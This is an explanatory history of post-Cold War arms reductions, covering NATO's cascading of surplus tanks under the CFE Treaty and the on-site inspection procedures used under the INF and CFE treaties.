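If the donor had cut up 100 of its own tanks, the group would also have ended with 1,400. Cascading doesn't change how many tanks are destroyed, but it lets the group destroy 100 old tanks and keep 100 newer ones.

This works only if the recipient is already at its maximum. A recipient that starts with R tanks, receives T and has a maximum of M must scrap R + T − M tanks, or none if the result is negative. With a maximum of 560, the second ally would have had to scrap only 40 tanks, and the group would have ended with 1,460. In the chapter on Germany in the volume by Bowers and colleagues, Otfried Nassauer warned that unused room below the maximums could let some countries' holdings grow substantially.

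### The NATO Equipment Transfer Plan

The US Congress authorised the American transfers in December 1991. Under the law, now in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, the transfers were meant to strengthen NATO's forces, make their equipment more uniform and share the burden of defence more evenly. The president could give away tanks, armoured combat vehicles (ACVs) and artillery that had been in Europe when the treaty was signed and that American forces there no longer needed. NATO could pay for inspection, repair and transport. The president also had to preserve the military balance in the Eastern Mediterranean, which in practice meant between Greece and Turkey.

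The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the results from a report by the US Under Secretary of Defense, dated 30 August 1994.

| Donor | Tanks | ACVs | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,994 | 636 | 180 |
| Germany | 287 | 437 | 131 |
| Netherlands | 169 | 104 | 171 |
| Italy | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Total | 2,450 | 1,274 | 482 |

NATO originally planned to move 2,578 tanks, 1,114 ACVs and 180 artillery pieces. The final programme involved slightly fewer tanks and far more artillery. Turkey received 932 of the American tanks, Greece 671, Spain 311 and Portugal 80. Counting all the donors, Greece and Turkey received three-quarters of the tanks and almost all the artillery.

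When the CFE treaty was signed, it required the United States to cut 1,898 tanks, and the country gave away more than that. It also scrapped 639 M-47 tanks and four M-44 howitzers, although the Senate committee had expected in 1991 that transfers would leave it with nothing to destroy. The M-47 dated from the early 1950s, and probably no ally wanted it.

The 632 M-47s scrapped at Buccino included the first American reductions under the CFE Treaty, on 28 January 1993. Contractors there scrapped an average of just over two tanks a day. The other seven M-47s and the howitzers went to a US Army depot at Germersheim in Germany. The United States did not have to transfer or scrap any aircraft or helicopters, because it was well below its maximum for both.

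Cascading surplus weapons to allies was mostly a one-off. The *Conventional Arms Report* (1996) in the *Nonproliferation Review* found that it still accounted for much of the trade that governments reported to the United Nations arms register for 1994, but according to the 1997 report, it was fading by 1995.

### Germany's two armies

Germany had the largest reduction liability after the Soviet Union. At reunification in October 1990, the West German army took over the East German army's equipment, including about 2,300 tanks and 6,600 armoured vehicles, but the government accepted the treaty limits originally meant for West Germany alone.

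Nassauer explains that Germany at first had few plants that could scrap these weapons, and that guarding the weapons kept soldiers from other work. Sending a tank to a country that would pay for the transport was faster and cheaper than storing and then destroying it. Officials also told members of parliament that exports would become harder once the CFE Treaty was ratified.

Turkey asked for East German weapons during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, and Germany then felt obliged to supply Greece as well. By April 1994 Turkey had received 300 East German BTR-60 personnel carriers and 170 West German Leopard 1 tanks. Greece had received 501 East German BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles and 75 Leopard 1s. The NATO plan lists only 85 of these 245 Leopards and apparently none of the BMP-1s, so its totals understate what the two countries received.

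Germany met its remaining obligations by destroying its oldest equipment. All 140 combat aircraft it destroyed were MiG-21s, although it had also inherited MiG-23s, Su-22s and MiG-29s. It scrapped T-54 and T-55 tanks before the newer T-72s.

Newer weapons were easier to sell. Shortly before reunification, the East German government agreed to sell an American dealer T-72s for $200,000 each and T-55s for $10,000 each, though Nassauer thinks the deal probably fell through. At those prices, a country had an incentive to destroy its T-55s and sell its T-72s, because destroying either tank earned the same credit under the treaty.

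The number of tanks Germany expected to destroy also fell. In March 1991 the head of the defence ministry's planning staff put it at 4,500, but Germany later notified a reduction commitment of 2,834. Nassauer attributes such decreases to exports and to the treaty's rules on reclassifying equipment. Wallner reports that Germany met a substantial part of its liability by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies, and that the cost of destruction was a strong incentive to do so.

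### Sales outside the treaty

Some of the German surplus went to countries that had not joined the CFE Treaty. Finland bought 100 T-72s, 110 BMP-1s and 447 artillery pieces, and Sweden agreed to buy about 800 MT-LB armoured vehicles at a very low price. Nassauer suggests that the sale to Sweden helped German industry win a contract for 120 new Leopard 2 tanks.

Unlike cascading, these exports went to buyers that had no treaty ceiling and did not have to scrap anything in return. The weapons no longer counted toward the totals in Europe, but they still worked. Wallner calls disarming Europe by arming other regions "at best a morally questionable undertaking", though the treaty allowed it.

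Wallner reports that several countries reduced their liabilities before the weapons had left, by using the exemption for weapons awaiting export. In 1995 Russia declared several hundred weapons, most of them in its border regions, to be due for removal from the treaty area, a category that did not exist in the treaty.

NATO's secretary general told Human Rights Watch in June 1998 that the alliance had made no inventory of excess weapons and did not set its members' export policies.

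The United States also gave away weapons outside the CFE programme. According to a Federation of American Scientists study described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shares Weaponry With World, Report Says*, the Pentagon had given away 3,900 heavy tanks since 1990, about twice as many as it moved under the NATO plan.

### Did the recipients scrap their old tanks?

The programme drew criticism while Yugoslavia was at war. *Nato adds fuel to Balkans arms race* (Block, 1993) reported that the British American Security Information Council, a think tank, had calculated that Greece had already received 916 tanks, which increased its stock by 49 percent, and Turkey 1,057, an increase of 27 percent. Independent experts said that neither country appeared to be destroying its old tanks. They feared that NATO was turning the region into a dumping ground for weapons that might be used in a wider Balkan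 war.

The British government gave lower figures that October. Baroness Chalker, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords that Greece had received 843 tanks and Turkey 837, according to Hansard (1993), the official record of Parliament. In another answer, she said both countries had "already destroyed over 100 tanks" and would continue (Hansard, 1993). Even by these figures, deliveries were far ahead of destruction, which the treaty allowed because the recipients had until November 1995 to get down to their ceilings.

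The table compares what each recipient got under the NATO plan with the change in its declared holdings between July 1992 and November 1995, as given by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Recipient | Tanks received | Change in tanks held | ACVs received | Change in ACVs held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 1,017 | −400 | 534 | +391 |
| Greece | 840 | −236 | 350 | +892 |
| Spain | 311 | −228 | 100 | −24 |
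| Denmark | 110 | −156 | 0 | −13 |
| Norway | 92 | −35 | 136 | +79 |
| Portugal | 80 | +28 | 154 | +87 |
| Total | 2,450 | −1,027 | 1,274 | +1,412 |

The experts' fear about old tanks did not come true. The six countries took in 2,450 tanks and still ended with 1,027 fewer, so they must have removed about 3,500. This estimate assumes that all deliveries came after July 1992 and that the countries acquired no other tanks. It also excludes any tanks in the part of south-eastern Turkey outside the treaty's area.

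By contrast, the six countries' holdings of armoured vehicles grew by more than the number they received under the plan, because several of them had room below their ceilings. Greece accounts for most of the growth. It received 350 vehicles under the plan and 501 BMP-1s from Germany, a total of 851, and its holdings rose by 892, so cascading added to its stock instead of replacing older vehicles.

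### Modernisation and the Greek-Turkish balance

Another objection was that NATO had destroyed obsolete weapons and kept everything useful. This was largely true of the M-47s and MiG-21s. The treaty counted weapons regardless of quality, so any state with a choice would scrap its worst ones first. Cascading extended that choice to the whole alliance, because the United States could give a surplus tank to Turkey, which would then destroy an obsolete one.

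The recipients' armies became more modern, as NATO intended. When the programme began, a NATO source quoted by Block said it would "significantly improve Turkey's fighting capability". If Greece kept all 840 tanks from the plan, they made up almost half of the 1,735 it declared in November 1995. The equivalent share for Turkey was 39 percent.

Natalie Goldring, an analyst at BASIC, told the Los Angeles Times in 1996 that the United States had "vastly increased the ability of Greece and Turkey to fight each other". Marcy Agmon, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, worried more about sales of advanced new weapons than about surplus.

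The holdings data only partly support Goldring's view. Both countries ended with fewer tanks, and Greece went from 66 for every 100 Turkish ones in July 1992 to 67 in November 1995. Their artillery holdings also changed little. But Greece went from 70 armoured vehicles for every 100 Turkish ones to 95, even though the donors had tried to divide their gifts proportionally.

The numbers therefore do not show an arms race in tanks, but they are not enough to tell whether the two armies had become more dangerous to each other. A smaller force with newer tanks may be stronger than a larger one with old tanks, and the treaty's data exchanges did not measure combat strength.

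### Savings and common equipment

Defenders of cascading argued on practical grounds that it saved money. Donors avoided the expense of destroying usable tanks, and recipients got better weapons for little or nothing. Malcolm Rifkind, the British defence secretary, said the Yugoslav war was no reason to change the programme, which he said helped NATO adapt to the new conditions in Europe. Chalker later told the Lords that cascading let NATO "maximise its defence capabilities", according to Hansard.

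Donors did save on destruction, but much of the work passed to poorer allies. Greece and Turkey together had to remove roughly 2,500 tanks to make room for the donated ones and meet their ceilings. At one point Greece delayed German deliveries because it could not pay for the transport. The alliance as a whole saved on destruction only by disarming less, where a recipient had room to keep its old weapons too, as Greece did with armoured vehicles.

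The argument about common equipment holds for the Leopards and for the American-designed M-113 personnel carriers that Germany gave to Greece and Turkey, but not for the BMP-1s and BTR-60s. The German army had rejected most East German weapons partly because they depended on Russian spare parts and did not fit its technical standards. Greece and Turkey took on the same problems when they accepted the East German vehicles.

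Greece was still using the BMP-1s three decades later. In October 2022 it received the first of its used Marder infantry fighting vehicles from Germany, according to ot.gr's *First Marder 1A3 IFVs arrived in Greece* (2022), and agreed to send BMP-1s to Ukraine in return. The defence publisher Mönch describes the exchange as one for one. The vehicles promised to Ukraine were probably East German ones that Germany had given to Greece instead of scrapping.

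## What inspectors watched, recorded and signed

Under the CFE Treaty, Turkey could scrap an old tank without foreign inspectors present, as long as it had told the other states when and where they could watch. The INF Treaty was stricter. According to Harahan, neither side could destroy any item on the treaty's list, apart from training equipment and fixed structures, unless a team from the other side was there to record it.

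INF teams therefore usually stayed from the first check to the last cut. CFE teams could do the same, but they often saw only the beginning or the end of the work and used serial numbers to connect the two.

| | INF elimination | CFE reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's notice of the work | At least 30 days | At least 15 days before each reporting period |
| Inspectors' notice of arrival | At least 72 hours | At least 96 hours |
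| Could work start without inspectors? | No | Yes |
| What inspectors recorded before the work | Type and number of items | Type, number and serial numbers |
| Language of the report | English and Russian | One of six official languages |
| Owner's notice of completion | Within 48 hours | Within 7 days of the end of the reporting period |

### The arrival of an INF team

The owner of the missiles sent its notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, giving the site's name and coordinates and the estimated start and finish dates of the work. Missiles had to reach the site within 25 days of setting out, and the owner had to report each transfer within 48 hours of completing it, as Richter explains. The other side therefore knew where each batch had come from.

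The inspecting side replied with its arrival time and the names of its inspectors and aircrew. An elimination team could have up to 20 inspectors, twice the limit for visits to missile bases, and at least two had to speak the host's language. The inspectors came from a list of no more than 200 people. The host had already reviewed this list and could reject names on it.

At the airport, the hosts examined the team's equipment, which could include measuring devices, scales, radiation detectors and cameras. They impounded anything that had no use in the inspection and kept it until the team left the country. Equipment left between visits went into a store that neither side could open alone.

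The inspectors could bring their own instant camera, but only their escorts could take pictures with it, at the inspectors' request. Each picture was produced in two prints, and each side kept one so that neither could later produce a different version. Because the escorts took the pictures, the host could also keep anything secret out of the frame.

### From the first count to the last signature

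When the inspectors reached the site, the hosts gave them a schedule of the work. The inspectors compared it with the notice their government had received and checked that the right items were there. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* required an inspector to confirm and record the type and number of items immediately before the destruction began, looking inside canisters if necessary.

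Lajoie, OSIA's director, wrote in *The INF Treaty* that his inspectors routinely measured missiles even when they knew the type well, and brought scales in case they wanted to weigh something. Soviet inspectors did the same. Harahan's history includes a photograph of one reading the scales before a Pershing II was destroyed at Longhorn.

The inspectors' next steps depended on the method of destruction. When a stage was to be burned, they checked it for instruments and watched it until it had burned out. After an explosion, they had to go back to the site and confirm that nothing was left of the missile, although Lajoie thought the result was already clear from a distance.

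A visit to an elimination site lasted about ten days on average, according to Richter. Cutting up cruise missiles was quicker but more tiring to watch. Lajoie wrote that the Air Force at Davis-Monthan usually sawed through a batch of missiles and canisters over one weekend, working 48 hours without a break. The inspectors could split into groups as small as two, which probably helped them cover the nights.

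Inspectors who saw a crew depart from the agreed procedure could not order it to stop. They could only remind their escorts that the crew had to follow the procedure strictly. Their signature gave them more influence, because the team leader and a host representative both had to confirm in writing that the work was complete. Lajoie wrote that his teams signed only when they were fully satisfied.

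The team had two hours after the inspection to hand over a written report in both languages. It gave the site, the type of inspection and the number of items, with any photographs and diagrams. It also included the measurements, which a member of each side had already signed when the inspectors took them. The hosts could add comments.

If inspectors saw something that did not clearly fit the treaty, they asked the escorts to explain it. They could also have it photographed, and if the explanation did not settle the matter, they recorded an ambiguity in the report. The report had to be factual, and neither team could state in it whether the other side had complied. Richter notes that this judgement was up to the governments.

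### Odd trainers and short canisters at Davis-Monthan

Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd, who escorted Soviet teams in the western United States, described an awkward moment at Davis-Monthan in an interview that Harahan published. Soviet inspectors noticed that one of the training versions of the American cruise missile looked different from the others. It contained a fuel bladder, which crews had used to practise filling and emptying the missile.

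The inspectors spent about an hour asking why. Boyd and the Air Force staff explained that the trainers had been built to teach different tasks within the same missile system.

On another occasion, several launch canisters for missiles that had served overseas were 20 inches (51 centimetres) shorter than the one in the official photographs in the Memorandum of Understanding (MOU). Boyd inferred from the inspectors' questions that they suspected the United States of having more models of cruise missile than it had declared. He said it did not, and that the inspectors never accused the Americans of trying to deceive them.

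The Soviet team noted in its report that some trainers differed from the description in the MOU, but it did not record either episode as an ambiguity. That was reasonable, because the Air Force was about to destroy the items anyway. A short canister mattered more as a clue to what might exist elsewhere, which inspectors could not determine by measuring the canisters at Davis-Monthan.

The episodes also show a drawback of detailed photographs and dimensions. These made differences easy to spot, but many differences between mass-produced items have innocent causes. The inspectors had to decide which ones to note formally, and they relied partly on the host's explanation.

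### A CFE inspection

CFE states announced their reductions for calendar reporting periods of 30 to 90 days. Before each period, each state reducing weapons told the others which site it would use, how many weapons of each type it would reduce there, and by which procedure. It also named the units that had given up the weapons, so inspectors who later visited those units knew which weapons should be gone.

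The owner also had to give the latest time at which a team could arrive and still see the weapons intact. It could not refuse a reduction inspection, and these visits did not count toward the quotas that limited inspections of military bases. It had to accept only one team at a time at each site, although a team could include inspectors from several countries.

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, an American government commentary, explains that a team could stay for the whole reporting period or watch any part of it. The team could also see the weapons before the work began, leave to inspect another site and return at the end. Inspectors called these two visits the opening and closing inspections.

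At the opening inspection, the team wrote down the weapons' serial numbers or put its own marks on them. At Szabadszállás in Hungary, for example, an American team recorded the numbers of 53 items on 17 March 1993 before crews cut them up. At a closing inspection, the team looked for the same numbers or marks on the wreckage.

Two rules helped the inspectors match them. The owner had to keep a working register at the site, listing each weapon's factory serial number and the dates work on it began and ended. It also had to keep the parts the treaty listed for destruction, such as a tank's hull, turret and gun, for at least three days after the reporting period, unless inspectors finished checking them sooner.

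Before leaving, the team gave its escorts a report listing the weapons, serial numbers and procedures the inspectors had observed. The escorts could add comments and had an hour to countersign, unless the two sides agreed on more time. Each side kept a copy, and the Joint Consultative Group (JCG) normally received one too.

The signatures therefore served different purposes under the two treaties. An INF team leader's signature confirmed that an elimination was complete. A CFE team leader's signature was evidence about a reduction, but the owner could claim credit for the reduction even if no team had come, in which case the only records were the owner's register and notices.

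### Why a tank had to arrive in one piece

The CFE protocol required each weapon to arrive at the reduction site as a "complete assembly". The text published by the Federation of American Scientists lists the required parts but does not define the term. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction*, the term meant that these parts had to be joined together.

The rule was meant to stop states from collecting parts of derelict weapons and passing them off as newly dismantled ones. Suppose an army had 100 working tanks and enough old hulls, turrets and guns in its scrapyards to make up ten more. If it could present the parts in stacks, it could claim ten reductions and still have 100 working tanks.

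This trick was still possible with assembled tanks, because a workshop could have bolted old parts together. But the parts would have had to fit, and the work would have taken time and a crane. An assembled tank, unlike a stack of turrets, also looked like the one in the official photographs.

### Four ambiguities in 110 missions

American team leaders recorded four ambiguities in their 110 reduction missions. All four concerned how the owner had presented the weapons, not whether a crew had destroyed them.

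The first came at Dąbrowa Górnicza in Poland in October 1992. Lieutenant Colonel Edward Gallagher's team found 43 T-55 tanks taken apart and stacked. The inspectors could not tell whether the parts came from tanks that counted under the treaty or from spares. The Poles replied that the parts were easier to transport this way and that the wrecking ball worked better on separate parts.

Gallagher recorded the ambiguity, but his team also wrote down the components' serial numbers and watched the smashing for three days. The team confirmed that Poland had reduced all 43 tanks. Poland later began presenting its weapons assembled.

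Two of the other cases involved missing turrets, both at Trenčín, a Slovak repair works that the Czech and Slovak republics shared as a reduction site. On 1 September 1993, Major Marc Lieber's team recorded 50 OT-64 personnel carriers, six of which had no turrets, although the official photographs showed turrets. The Czech escorts said technicians had removed the turrets before the treaty was signed, as part of a programme to modify BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles.

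In November, Gallagher found 38 OT-62 carriers at Trenčín, ten of them without machine-gun turrets. The Slovak escort leader said the OT-62 came in two versions and only the "A" model had a turret. Gallagher pointed out that the photographs of the OT-62 showed a turret. His team confirmed the destruction of three vehicles, including two without turrets, and left the others for a closing inspection. The JCG later approved "OT-62, without turret" as a new entry on its lists.

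The missing OT-62 turrets made little military difference, since Slovakia could have salvaged them anyway. Gallagher objected that the vehicles did not match the model in the photographs. The JCG could settle this by correcting the list, without deciding whether anyone had broken the rules.

At Nový Jičín in the Czech Republic, on 30 March 1994, Lieutenant Colonel Fred Busing's team found that technicians had already taken apart 15 T-55 tanks and had started on 14 others. The Czechs said that all the required parts were there in one place. They and the Poles took "complete assembly" to mean a complete set of parts, while the Americans thought the parts had to be attached.

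Gallagher was more lenient at Szabadszállás, where 18 old T-34 tanks had no breech blocks. His hosts showed him documents showing that technicians had destroyed 86 breech blocks at the Csepel Iron Works in July 1989, more than a year before the treaty was signed. He accepted this and recorded only a comment. The documents did not prove that the 86 blocks included the 18 missing ones, but his hosts were unlikely to be hiding military strength in T-34s without breech blocks.

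The count of four ambiguities is low, but it covers only American-led inspections. It also depends on what each team leader considered worth recording, as Gallagher's decision in Hungary shows.

### The missing wreckage at Trenčín

In early October 1993, Major Henry Storey took a multinational team to Trenčín for a closing inspection of 50 OT-64s. On arrival, the team learned that Hungarian inspectors had confirmed the reduction of 44 of them nine days earlier, on 28 September. The hosts had since scrapped the wreckage.

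These may have been the same 50 vehicles that Lieber had seen on 1 September, since 44 of those had turrets. If so, NATO had a list of their serial numbers but nothing to compare it with. Storey's team had no definite proof of its own that the 44 vehicles were gone, so it had to rely on Hungary's word.

The hosts had probably not broken any rule. They had to keep wreckage for three days only if nobody had finished inspecting it, and the treaty did not specify which country the inspectors had to come from. It also did not prohibit members of the same group from inspecting each other, or limit the number of such visits. A host could turn away a second team while the first was still there, so an inspection by a neighbour could also keep NATO inspectors out for a time.

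The treaty's negotiators had expected East and West to check each other. By 1993 the Warsaw Pact no longer existed, and some of its former members were as curious about their neighbours' armies as about those of most NATO countries. A Hungarian team had good reasons to look closely at Slovak reductions, so its report was probably reliable. NATO objected that its members could not verify every reduction themselves. They regarded being able to do so as a basic principle of the treaty.

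### Mixed teams and the VERITY database

Similar cases had come up several times before Storey's visit. In January 1993, NATO's Verification Coordinating Committee, which scheduled the alliance's inspections, had invited all the CFE states to discuss them. It proposed that NATO give Eastern inspectors places on Western-led teams if their governments stopped leading inspections within their own group.

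Eastern governments could also ask for a particular site, and the committee would try to place their inspectors on a team going there. This let them see their neighbours' weapons without the expense of leading an inspection. NATO also agreed to share all the data on reduction inspections in its VERITY database.

The arrangement did not end the problem at once, since the Hungarian inspection at Trenčín took place eight months later. But a government that could put its own inspector on a NATO team, or look up the results afterwards, had less need to send a separate team.

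The United States led its own inspection missions and also placed individual inspectors, known as "singletons", on teams led by its NATO allies. As a result, Americans took part in about 70 percent of the reduction inspections.

Pooling the reports also made the serial numbers more useful. An inspector at one site could not know whether an owner had already claimed credit for the same tank elsewhere, but anyone with the reports from all the sites could search for duplicates.

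### Watching throughout or checking before and after

An inspector who watches a rocket stage continuously from the first check until its case is crushed can tell that it is the same stage without a serial number. Constant observation also lets the inspector see how the stage is destroyed. This was necessary under the INF Treaty because it banned measuring instruments during a burn, and a crushed motor case would not have shown whether it had carried any.

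This method was weakest at the beginning, because a side that wanted to keep a missile could have presented a good copy and let the inspectors watch the copy being destroyed from start to finish. Measuring and weighing made this harder. So did the destruction itself, since a dummy filled with concrete could not have burned for almost a minute like a real Pershing II motor, and cutting a cruise missile lengthwise exposed the inside.

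Inspectors at Kapustin Yar stopped watching when they withdrew for the explosions, which in theory gave the crew a chance to swap a missile. To do so, the crew would have had to remove a load of more than 40 tonnes unnoticed and replace it with something that exploded just as violently.

Checking before and after destruction took much less of the inspectors' time. A team could record the numbers on 50 vehicles in a day or two, go home, and come back weeks later to compare them with the numbers on the wrecks. A match showed that the numbered parts had been destroyed. This was usually enough for the CFE Treaty, because the damage was visible afterwards and it hardly mattered what the crew had done in between.

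But the owner could be alone with its weapons for most of a reporting period. It could have moved the number plate from a good tank to a worn-out one, or cut out the metal stamped with the number and welded it onto another hull, and then destroyed the worn-out tank in place of the good one. Inspectors could make this harder by recording the numbers of several components, as Gallagher's team did in Poland, or by adding their own marks, which a forger would also have had to copy.

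Such a forgery would also have gained the owner little. Each swap would have saved one tank, which the owner would then have had to hide whenever inspectors visited its bases.

A single visit gave inspectors less proof than either method. With only an opening inspection, the team knew that the tanks existed but not that anyone had destroyed them. With only a closing inspection, it could see that the wrecks' numbers matched a register the owner had written, but it could not check whether the wrecks had arrived as complete tanks, because the crew had already cut them up.

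To match numbers, inspectors also needed wreckage they could still identify, so this method could not work for the small pieces that came out of Germany's "cheese slicer".

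## Checking for hidden, moved or newly built weapons

Inspectors who watched a crew destroy a missile learned nothing about missiles the owner had not brought to the site. A government that wanted to cheat could leave weapons off its declaration, move them to a place the treaty did not cover, or build replacements. The INF Treaty included four other kinds of inspection to guard against this.

| Inspection | Where | When | Purpose |
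|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Listed sites except missile production plants | 1 July to 29 August 1988 | Confirm the declared numbers |
| Closeout | Sites the owner said it had closed | Within 60 days of the closure | Confirm that the weapons and their structures had gone |
| Short-notice | Listed sites, open or closed, except missile production plants | 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, 10 a year for the last five | Confirm that nothing had come back |
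| Portal monitoring | The gates of one plant in each country | Continuously, for up to 13 years | Confirm that no banned missiles came out |

### The first count

In the summer of 1988, American teams made 114 baseline inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams made 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Together they recorded 7,681 listed items.

The host knew that inspectors could visit all these sites within 60 days, but not in what order. A team of up to ten people landed at a fixed airport and named its site between four and 24 hours later, Richter explains. The host then had one hour to stop any missiles or launchers from leaving that site, and nine hours to get the team there. Some inspectors could stand at the exits and check any vehicle big enough to carry a listed item while the others searched. The team had 24 hours to finish.

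The ban on removals protected the count at a single base, but the host could still have moved undeclared missiles from a base awaiting inspection to one that inspectors had already left. This would have been risky, because from the end of August inspectors could return at short notice. It would also have been unnecessary, because the host could have kept the missiles at a site it had never listed.

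### Closed bases and surprise visits

To close a base, a country had to give 30 days' notice, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Closeout Inspections*. It also had to remove all the missiles and equipment, destroy the launch pads and other missile structures, and stop all work connected with the missiles. If no inspectors came within 60 days, the base counted as closed anyway, but in practice both sides inspected every base.

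The Soviet Union had emptied 16 sites and the United States five before the treaty took effect, so a single visit to each site served as both baseline and closeout inspection. One of the Soviet sites was Hranice in Czechoslovakia, which SS-12 missiles had left in March 1988. According to a Czech newspaper report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, American inspectors searched the barracks, the vehicle pool and a former firing position there that July. They also checked some vehicles belonging to the Czechoslovak army unit that had taken over the barracks.

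Short-notice inspections discouraged an owner from reopening a closed base. They followed the same timetable as the baseline visits, so the host had about ten hours at most to hide anything. Each side could make 185 such inspections over 13 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, and both used all 60 allowed in the first three years.

Some former SS-20 bases were harder to check because the Soviet Union reused them for the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile that also travelled in a sealed canister on a launch vehicle. American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the solution, which relied on the neutrons that nuclear warheads give off:

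1. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base. They recorded the pattern of neutrons outside the canisters, which differed because the SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one.
2. At a converted base, inspectors took the same measurement and compared it with the reference reading.
3. If the readings differed by no more than 50 percent, the missile passed. If they differed by more, the host had to open the canister.
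4. Whatever the readings, inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened.

The random opening was a useful backup check because an SS-20 with two of its warheads removed might have given a reading close to an SS-25's.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

Inspectors used portal monitoring to check for newly built missiles. The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, had assembled SS-12s, SS-20s and SS-23s and was still assembling SS-25s. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant, watched its gates around the clock and patrolled its fence, but they could not go inside.

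A finished SS-25 left the plant in a canister and a railcar much like those used for the SS-20, and the two missiles had similar first stages. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* identifies the second stage as the main difference, at 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25. The SS-20 figure is well below the 4.60 metres given in the Memorandum of Understanding (MOU), so it probably covers only part of the stage. Inspectors therefore had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres inside a closed canister.

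The treaty let them have a canister opened eight times a year, on missiles they chose at random. This would have caught a large violation more easily than a small one. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year and ten were disguised SS-20s. The chance of finding at least one would have been:

1 − (70/80 × 69/79 × … × 63/73) ≈ 0.67

With only one disguised missile among the 80, the chance would have been one in ten.

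The United States built CargoScan, a large X-ray machine, to check every missile. A cable pulled the railcar through a shielded building while the machine measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. Technicians did not install the X-ray source until January 1990, 18 months after the first inspectors arrived. Until then, the inspectors had only external measurements and the eight openings a year.

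### The railcar dispute of March 1990

Lifflander (2015), a former inspector at Votkinsk, calls what happened next a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. The Americans considered CargoScan ready, but Soviet officials disagreed and raised concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes. They may have worried about the tapes because these would have held images of a missile that the Soviet Union was still deploying.

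On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the two sides agreed to keep the railcar under constant watch in a building in the American compound while their governments discussed the problem.

On the evening of 9 March, plant officials said that they were taking the railcar away and that others would leave without a scan. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States a treaty right. He had the railcar photographed and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, which it did. Two more missiles left that day after only a manual inspection.

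Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the scanner. It was in regular use by the end of the month.

Two unscanned missiles would have made little military difference, even if both had been SS-20s. Baker's protest was more about precedent, because a plant that skipped the scan once could do so again. The dispute also showed an advantage of keeping inspectors at the gate, since they knew within minutes that something had left without a proper check.

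In a later, smaller incident, a training missile and an empty canister left Votkinsk. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1997), which covers 1995, found that Russia had broken several INF provisions. Russia expressed regret and blamed a misunderstanding at the plant about the canister.

### Magna and the plants without monitors

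Soviet inspectors had an easier job at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made Pershing II motors until 1987, because the United States was not building any missile that resembled a banned one. It offered the plant for monitoring mainly so that both sides would have the same inspection rights. The inspectors could stop any vehicle carrying a missile stage, or cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

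Each side could monitor only one of the other's plants. The MOU listed three Soviet plants for final missile assembly, including Votkinsk, and the treaty exempted all three from ordinary inspections. American inspectors therefore had no right to visit the other two or wait outside their gates. They could inspect factories that had made launchers, and in July 1988 they visited two of these, in Sverdlovsk and Petropavlovsk.

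### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The most serious gap in the INF count came to light in March 1990. The Roanoke Times' *Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact* (1990) reported that an American military mission driving through East Germany had photographed what looked like a battalion of SS-23s with East German markings. The Soviet Union had announced five months earlier that it had destroyed all its SS-23s.

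The United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation after an East German news report about the SS-23 missiles. Soviet officials replied that they had sent some to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, according to the Roanoke Times (1990). The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) later reported that each country had received 24, for a total of 72. The Soviet Union had declared and destroyed 239, so nearly a quarter of the known SS-23s were missing from the declared count.

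The Soviet government argued that it had not violated the treaty because it had transferred the missiles before signing, and the three recipients were not parties to it. The United States accused the Soviets of negotiating in bad faith, since all SS-23s were supposed to be declared and destroyed.

The Soviet reply had some legal merit, because the treaty covered only missiles belonging to the two superpowers. It left out West Germany's Pershing IAs for the same reason, but everyone at the talks knew about those missiles. Hyde (1990), in *The SS-23 Issue*, accused the Soviet Union of hypocrisy for complaining about the German missiles while hiding its own transfers.

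Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, was a critic of arms control, but he gave a detailed account of the American failure. In 1988 the Pentagon published an estimate of just over 75 SS-23s. The Soviet Union declared 200 when it signed the treaty and added 39 before the treaty took effect. Because the declaration was so much higher than the American estimate, officials had little reason to suspect that it was incomplete. According to Hyde, they had "no inkling" of the other missiles until the new East European governments disclosed them.

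More thorough work by INF inspectors would not have uncovered these SS-23s, because the team at Hranice could search a listed Soviet base but had no right to visit the Czechoslovak army's own missile bases.

Destroying the missiles took years. Germany and the Czech Republic destroyed theirs, but in 1997 Bulgaria and Slovakia still had fewer than ten each, and cited cost, the environment and national security as reasons for keeping them. By then the United States had secured the destruction of the connecting sections that would have let the missiles carry nuclear warheads. Richter notes that the allies finished destroying their missiles of this class in 2002, without INF inspections. In the State Department paper *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, Ford (2020) counts the transfers among the early INF problems that the parties eventually resolved.

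### Tanks in the navy

The CFE Treaty faced similar problems on a larger scale, though the Soviet Union did not keep the weapons secret. It moved more than 50,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals in 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The move was legal because no one had signed the treaty yet, but some observers suspected the Soviet military of trying to get around its limits.

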